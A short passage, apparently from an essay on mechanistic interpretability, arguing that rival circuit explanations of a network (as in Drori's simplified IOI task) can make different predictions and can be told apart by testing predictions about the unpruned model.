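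They also raise the possibility that a unique explanation is unattainable, and compare the situation to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but make identical predictions. The comparison is reassuring only if rival explanations of a network also agree on everything that can be tested, and the two rules in Drori's simplified IOI task did not. A pragmatist who needs to know what the model will do on new inputs therefore also has reason to find out which rule it follows. Ablation on the original prompts can't settle this, but it can be settled by testing a prediction about the unpruned model, like the one Gao and colleagues made for long nested lists.
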